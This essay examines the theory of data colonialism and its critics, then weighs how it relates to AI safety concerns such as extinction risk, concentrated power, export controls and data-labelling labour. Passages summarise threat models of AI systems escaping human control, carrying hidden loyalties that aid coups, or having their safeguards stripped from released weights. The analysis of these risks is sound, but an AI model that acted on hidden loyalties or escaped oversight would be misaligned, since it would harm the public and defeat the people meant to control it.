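Empires tried to rule at the lowest possible cost, so they ruled through local intermediaries, whom historians call compradors. Couldry and Mejias mention go-betweens, describing them as indigenous interpreters who feared something worse, but Slobodian objects that the entire history of colonialism depended on such arrangements. Colonialism also depended on exchange, however unequal. The silver mine at Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, mattered mainly because China wanted silver and had little interest in most other European goods.

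A defender of the data colonialism theory could accept this. The Kenyan government's attempted sale of Safaricom shares and Johannesburg's locally run cameras are both easier to understand if the theory includes compradors (local intermediaries who profit from serving foreign interests) as well as colonisers and colonised.

Slobodian's remarks about experience are harder to answer. People under colonial rule could hardly fail to notice it, whereas most users need a third party to tell them that a company is harvesting their data. Users also get real pleasures in return, such as films, music and fewer trips to distant shops. Couldry and Mejias call this "the myth of convenience", and Slobodian asks what happens if people don't want to be liberated. Benefits don't prove that the terms are fair, and Slobodian himself says colonial trade also brought people things they wanted. But M-PESA's customers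 would be right to object to being told that their gains were a myth.

More than half of Americans have a stake in the big technology companies' profits, either directly or through pensions and funds. Slobodian therefore suggests that users in rich countries are less like "digital natives" than like creoles, exploited and profiting at once. This seriously weakens the idea that all users are on one side and the owners on the other, but it does much less to defend the companies in poorer countries. A Californian with a retirement account gets back a little of what the industry makes from her, while Rogelio's family in Venezuela presumably doesn't. If anything, the argument brings back the old division between North and South that Couldry and Mejias wanted their theory to move beyond.

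In *AI's Colonial Reckoning*, Couldry and Mejias (2026) reduce colonialism to two principles: a drive to seize vast assets around the world for the benefit of an extractive elite, and a mindset that justifies the seizure. They think AI companies present at least a prima facie case of colonialism. The companies treat nearly everything that writers, musicians and artists have made as fair game for training their models, and their infrastructure uses a great deal of land and natural resources. Couldry and Mejias still regard the term as more than a metaphor, and as the most accurate description of the relations AI corporations have established over human life.

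They also concede Slobodian's point that capitalism remains the "world-ordering mode of production". They describe their aim as tracing the colonial continuities that led to capitalism's present stage, while remembering that the present is not "a cheap copy of the past". They insist on distinguishing colonialism from empire, which they associate with political structures.

Slobodian's reminder that empires were a form of statecraft counts against the title of Hao's *Empire of AI* more than against data colonialism. But the points about compradors, exchange and widely shared profits bear on colonialism as well as empire. The two principles are also very broad. An international mining company with a persuasive account of how it aids development would satisfy both. Many people would call that colonial, but then the word no longer describes anything specific to data.

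### What would colonialism predict?

A theory of capitalism is enough to predict that companies will look for cheap inputs, weak rules and customers who can't easily leave. To explain more, the comparison with colonialism should predict something else as well.

One possible prediction of the colonial comparison is that companies will take what they could have bought and say they do it for everyone's good. Generative AI fits this well. A company can train a model on a song posted online without spying on the songwriter, so a theory of appropriation explains the case better than a theory of surveillance. This gives the comparison an advantage over Zuboff's work, but not much of one over David Harvey's work on dispossession, which already covers this kind of taking. The comparison probably does help explain how companies justify the taking, because it connects today's claims that maximal data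 collection will help develop and save the world with a long series of similar claims. But that is an interpretation of what companies say, and others could attribute the claims to marketing.

Geography offers a clearer test. Slobodian quotes a prediction by Couldry and Mejias that the footprint of data colonialism will be "overlaid upon the 500-year-old map of historical colonialism". This prediction fits poorly with who holds power in AI. Spain and Portugal built the first empires on that map, and neither is a leading power in AI. The United States began as a group of colonies. China gave up ports and territory to foreign powers in the nineteenth century, and it now makes its own hardware, software and apps, with high-end AI chips as the main exception. Couldry and Mejias acknowledged this in 2021, when they listed the two poles, China and the West, among the differences between the new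 colonialism and the old.

The prediction is better supported as a claim about who gets hurt. Couldry and Mejias think that companies can extract data anywhere, but that the consequences are particularly bad where colonialism left its legacy. An essay in Positions Politics describes something like this in Nairobi, where Chinese technology ventures have built on British colonial planning and the racial divisions that came with it.

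However, poverty would predict much of the same pattern. Venezuelans turned to data work when their economy collapsed, about two centuries after Spanish rule ended. A researcher could separate the two explanations by comparing equally poor countries with different colonial histories, or by following a single institution through time, as Halpern recommends. *Critical data studies with Latin America* (2024) instead uses dependency theory, which explains the position of poor countries by their subordinate place in the world economy.

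China raises another difficulty for the theory. Couldry and Mejias count it as a coloniser, but if it had remained dependent on American platforms, they could just as easily have called it a colony. The theory fits both outcomes, so it did not predict either.

### Boycotts, states, trusts and strikes

People who disagree over the word "colonialism" agree to some extent on what should be done, which makes the disagreement matter less. Couldry and Mejias are helping to create the Non-Aligned Technologies Movement, named after the states that sided with neither bloc in the Cold War. Its supporters want people to boycott extractive technologies and governments to stop buying from the big companies or accepting their free products. They also want taxes and sanctions to repair the damage, and data and whatever companies make from it to go back to the people who generated it.

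Slobodian draws on the same history but puts much more weight on states. He imagines a "Silicon Bandung", named after the Indonesian city where Asian and African governments met in 1955, at which governments would defend their digital autonomy together. He sees a step towards it in Brazil, which has taken legal action against Elon Musk's X and is pushing for data centres on its own soil. Couldry and Mejias warn that technological sovereignty can be as much of a threat as data colonialism when it turns into nationalism, and cite Russia and Iran. Slobodian admits that China's censorship makes it a poor model. A country that builds its own data centres also has to live with their physical effects. EthicsLab's *Decolonising Digital Futures* (2024) summarises a talk by Sebastián Lehuedé whose themes included the environmental side of data colonialism.

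Couldry and Mejias are reasonable to warn against nationalism, but they need states more than that warning suggests. By their own theory, one person leaving a platform changes very little, and only governments can levy taxes or impose sanctions. Without government support, a boycott would probably be only symbolic.

Data trusts, which would manage data on behalf of the people it concerns, and co-operatively owned platforms would change ownership without relying on the nation. Slobodian derives both from the idea that users help create the value and can claim part of the profits. Couldry and Mejias should find this uncomfortable because they oppose paying people for data. A trust would fit their theory if it had the power to refuse data collection, but not if it mainly paid dividends.

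Workplace organising is the remedy that depends least on the colonial frame. Slobodian approves of technology workers who talk about walkouts and strikes instead of serfdom and empire, and he mentions staff at Google and Meta who opposed their employers' contracts with the Pentagon. Organising also best fits the complaints of data workers in Kenya and Venezuela. But a platform that can send its tasks to another country can often wait out a local strike, so Arun's advice that local movements work together across borders seems particularly apt.

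Some of this co-operation already exists among people who prefer different terms for what the industry does. Couldry and Posada, for example, both contributed to *Resisting Data Colonialism* (Acevedo, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023), a collection by members and allies of the Tierra Común network.

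## Does the critique conflict with concern about AI safety?

AI safety researchers worry mostly about dangers far larger than predatory loans or underpaid labelling work. They fear losing control of AI systems that are more capable than people and pursue goals nobody intended. They also fear catastrophic misuse, such as a terrorist group using AI to design a biological weapon. Many think either could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, which they call existential risk. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority".

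Someone can worry about AI safety and also believe that AI companies take people's data unfairly. But critics of data colonialism and people focused on AI safety still argue about which problem deserves attention, who should control AI, and who should be allowed to have it.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some of the bluntest complaints have come from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. When the extinction statement appeared, DAIR reissued an earlier response saying that the harms of "so-called AI" are "real and present". PopSci's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quotes Dylan Baker, a DAIR engineer, who called the new warning "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Baker's examples of neglected harms included exploited labour and stolen data, which are also the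 main concerns of critics who talk about colonialism. A *Nature* editorial that year made a similar argument, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more serious charge than distraction in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They say that the people pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do nearly any mental task, use "the language of 'safety' and 'benefiting humanity' to evade accountability". The acronym in the title stands for seven loosely connected beliefs popular in Silicon Valley, from transhumanism to longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Gebru and Torres trace the drive to build AGI back to Anglo-American eugenics.

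In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label “TESCREAL” is informative. Even if the history behind it is accurate, that history can't establish whether the danger from AI is real. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be dangerous regardless of which ideas had influenced its designers.

When Birhane complained about attention in 2020, she was objecting to optimism. At CyFyAfrica 2019, a large technology conference in Tangier, she found that the few people who raised possible harms were "buried under the excitement". Safety researchers could make a similar complaint about how audiences receive their warnings.

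Couldry and Mejias are more interested in who decides. In *Data Grab*, they write that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks AI's promise is worth the risk of destroying the world as we know it. They interpret this as a willingness to disrupt "social values and institutions", which is much milder than extinction, and suggest that Altman shouldn't be the one to accept that risk. A safety researcher would probably say they understate the risk, but would agree about Altman. Mejias and Couldry also list the claim that AI is smarter than humans among the industry's "civilising narratives", stories that justify data extraction much as missionaries and scientists once justified conquest.

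Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

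The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which people considered more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This looked like distraction, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found no such effect, so the earlier result was probably a fluke.

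Hoes told the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Some people on the safety side go further and think the research settles the matter. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that Hoes checked the distraction claim and it "simply is not true".

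Her caution makes sense, because a person can rate both worries highly, but foundations have limited money and parliamentary committees have limited time for hearings. The experiments also measured what people thought shortly after reading a few headlines, whereas the critics are talking about years of news coverage and policymaking. A 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, similarly counts the study as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that urgency about superintelligence already influences how resources are allocated.

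To show that this money came at the expense of work on present harms, someone would have to estimate what the donors would otherwise have done with it. Many people who pay for research on extinction risk might never have given anything to a union of data workers. Lawmakers can also address both concerns. The European Union's AI Act has rules for systems used in hiring and credit scoring, and separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models.

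*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions an earlier step in the argument, the claim that talk of extinction caused the hype and investment that critics dislike. ChatGPT could have caused both. The paper also finds that companies show strong concern about immediate harms because these damage their brands. But it accepts that executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation while promoting self-regulation.

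Present harms and existential risks may also be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing AI systems could make other existential risks worse. For example, a country whose citizens no longer trust any source of information would probably handle an engineered pandemic badly. If so, some work on present harms is also work to prevent extinction, but this argument gives little reason to address harms such as low pay, which may not affect humanity's survival.

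The distraction claim looks wrong about ordinary newspaper readers and unproven about institutions. Critics would have a stronger case if they could point to specific budgets or laws.

### Who gets to protect humanity?

Critics also complain that AI companies' warnings about AI make those companies look indispensable. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* observes that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are building the systems they warn against. When a company says that AI could kill everyone, and that it must therefore build AI before somebody less careful does, its conclusion serves its own interests. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* makes a similar point about the industry's belief that bigger models are better, which favors large technology companies because they control most of the computing power, data and talent needed to build such models.

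This is a good reason to distrust companies' accounts of their own role. It's a weaker objection to safety research as a whole, because many of the people most worried about extinction want nobody to build superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives little support to a company that claims to protect humanity by building it. Gebru and Torres want researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of on AGI. Their reasons are very different from Yudkowsky and Soares's, but a government that followed either pair's advice would stop much of the same work.

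Safety researchers have also studied concentrated power directly. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how humanity could lose control without any AI system rebelling. Governments and companies now have some reason to serve ordinary people because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI fills more of these roles, that reason weakens. The changes also reinforce each other, because a company that earns its money without employees can use it to lobby for laws that suit it, and a state that taxes such companies depends less on its citizens. Nobody has to intend the result, and each step might look sensible to the people taking it.

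*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers a deliberate seizure of power. Someone attempting a coup has always needed the co-operation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that obey one leader could replace them. Someone might also build a secret loyalty into systems that the army and government later adopt, or restrict the best tools for planning and hacking to a small group. The possible plotters include the heads of AI companies as well as heads of state, so the paper does not present the laboratories as humanity's guardians.

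These fears resemble some of Couldry's. He told Alves and Morato, in *Interview with Nick Couldry*, that the leaders of the technology industry stand for "an intensely concentrated oligarchy of profitable extraction". He also thinks the United States is trying to dominate AI globally and is prepared to use tariff threats against regulators in Brazil or the European Union who get in its way. Many AI experts are also concerned about power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 of them, and 23.5 per cent put the centralisation of power among their top three concerns for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was only slightly ahead at 26.8 per cent.

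Critics of data colonialism and AI safety researchers differ more in the remedies they propose than in what they fear. Davidson and colleagues want developers to audit models for hidden loyalties, train them to refuse to help with coups, and share the most powerful capabilities among several institutions that can check one another. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's autonomy in important areas, and taxing the revenue it generates. Couldry and Mejias would probably like the tax, but they told D'Alton in a 2024 interview that regulation is unlikely ever to be enough because it doesn't try to change how people live. They think newer European laws such as the AI Act have the same weakness as the General Data Protection Regulation, because they aim only to make data and AI markets work more fairly.

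The colonial critique and AI safety work are both partly about power, but neither can replace the other. Suppose that five companies dominated AI, each closely audited and none able to seize power. Davidson and colleagues would have much less to worry about, but Couldry and Mejias would still regard all five as colonisers. If the people who supplied the data jointly owned the most powerful model instead, that would answer much of the colonial critique, but the owners could still lose control of the model, or one of them could use it to make a weapon.

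### Who is allowed to have the technology?

The sharpest practical conflict is over access. Many safety researchers want limits on advanced chips, very large training runs, or the release of model weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a copy of the model. To a critic of colonialism, these limits can look like rich countries denying everyone else the tools that made them powerful.

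On 16 October 2026, for example, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Rivalry with the United States is probably another motive, as the headline suggests.

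Under such a rule, a hospital in Nairobi could use a restricted Chinese model through an app, but the supplier might need a licence to install it on the hospital's own computers. The hospital would benefit for as long as the supplier kept offering the app at an affordable price, but it would have to send its questions, and perhaps its patients' data, to somebody else's servers. The safety measure would then be helping to create almost exactly the kind of dependence that Birhane objects to.

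There is still a serious case for restricting the release of model weights. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. A company that hosts a model itself can at least watch for dangerous requests and cut off the people making them. If someone used a downloaded model to start a pandemic, poor countries with weak health systems would probably suffer most, so they have an interest in preventing it even if they have no say in the rules.

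But countries that restrict access to AI tend to exempt themselves and their allies. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule that capped exports of advanced chips to most of the world. It exempted 18 allies, all of them rich, and the next administration dropped the rule in May. Restrictions also have lasting effects, because a country that can't build or adapt models now will have fewer engineers able to do so later. It would then have to rely on foreign companies to decide which uses are safe, which languages are worth supporting, and what happens in a trade dispute.

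The strength of each case depends on how much the rule covers. The Kenyan model for diagnosing cassava disease that Birhane praises would presumably fall far below any sensible threshold for danger, so a narrow limit on models that can help design pathogens would not affect it, but a general cap on chips might. A fairer bargain could include promises like those in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that gave up the bomb were promised help with civilian nuclear technology and the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. Many non-nuclear states complain that the nuclear powers have not kept the second promise, so poorer countries would have good reason to ask for more than promises in a deal on AI.

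### Where the two concerns meet

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Billy Perrigo's January 2023 article in TIME, describes work that is relevant to both debates. OpenAI needed labelled examples to train a filter to recognise toxic text. It sent passages describing violence, hate speech and sexual abuse to Sama, an outsourcing firm whose workers in Kenya read and labelled them. The workers took home between US$1.32 and US$2 an hour, and those Perrigo interviewed said the material had left them mentally scarred. OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama US$12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered its other costs. Sama ended the work eight months early.

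The filter was a modest safety measure, meant to stop a chatbot from producing abuse rather than to prevent extinction. It was still worth having, and it probably protected some children. But that doesn't explain the wages, because OpenAI could have made the chatbot safer and also paid the workers more. The contracts were worth about US$200,000 in total, which would pay for 16,000 hours at US$12.50 an hour. Giving every worker another US$2 an hour would have cost about US$32,000.

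Better pay would not have made the passages less disturbing, though. Workers would also need shorter exposure, proper counselling and the right to refuse material. Couldry told Alves and Morato that work of this kind, which people accept because the world economy is so unequal, is "a form of violence on the bodies of those workers". AI systems can now do some of this sorting, which spares people the trauma but takes away the job.

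The other meeting place is the Vatican. On 15 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) about protecting the human person in the age of AI. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that the date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII addressed the conflict between labour and capital. Leo XIV's letter condemns a new form of colonialism, which Couldry and Mejias interpret as a warning about global corporate domination. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, attended the letter's presentation, according to Wikipedia's *Magnifica Humanitas*.

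A suspicious reader could see Olah's attendance as Anthropic borrowing the Church's moral authority, though a more generous reader could say he came to listen to a critic. His attendance shows that the charge of colonialism has moved well beyond academic journals and that people in the industry think the Pope's views on AI are worth hearing, but not that he or the company accepts the charge.

### What changes when AI works

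Birhane wrote in 2020 that AI was often "mathematical snake oil". More recently, Couldry called "artificial intelligence" a marketing term for probabilistic prediction, though he accepted that such prediction is useful. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), El Louadi challenged each step of the argument that superintelligence will destroy humanity, partly by arguing that models remained narrow.

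That last point is now badly out of date, because AI has proved conjectures that specialists had failed to prove for decades. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, including a version that a computer can check. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. OpenAI also proved that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory. Couldry may be right that these systems work by prediction, but we can infer little from that about what they can't do.

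Part of Birhane's charge still holds. She wrote largely about systems that claim to predict who will commit a crime or fail to repay a loan. A computer can check a proof line by line, but nothing comparable can check whether a lender has judged an applicant fairly. A company could sell a worthless scoring system and point to the mathematics as a reason to trust it, so buyers should still ask for evidence about the particular product.

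But AI has improved since chatbots struggled with school arithmetic, and critics can no longer assume that talk of powerful AI is just a sales pitch. Extinction is also harder to dismiss as science fiction, which weakens the argument that worrying about it distracts from present harms.

The more capable AI is, the more it matters who owns it. A company selling AI that doesn't work loses its power when customers find out, but a company whose AI can do research, write software and run an office keeps its customers because they need it. A country without such systems of its own would have to buy them on the owners' terms, and its graduates would compete with the systems for work. If only a few companies own the systems, most of the gains will probably go to them and their shareholders unless governments tax or share those gains.

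It may also change people's bargaining power. Couldry and Mejias describe companies that need data about human life as raw material, so people could in principle gain some power by withholding it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which institutions need people much less. If AI systems come to learn mainly from problems they generate and answers a computer can check, a data boycott will have very little effect on their owners.
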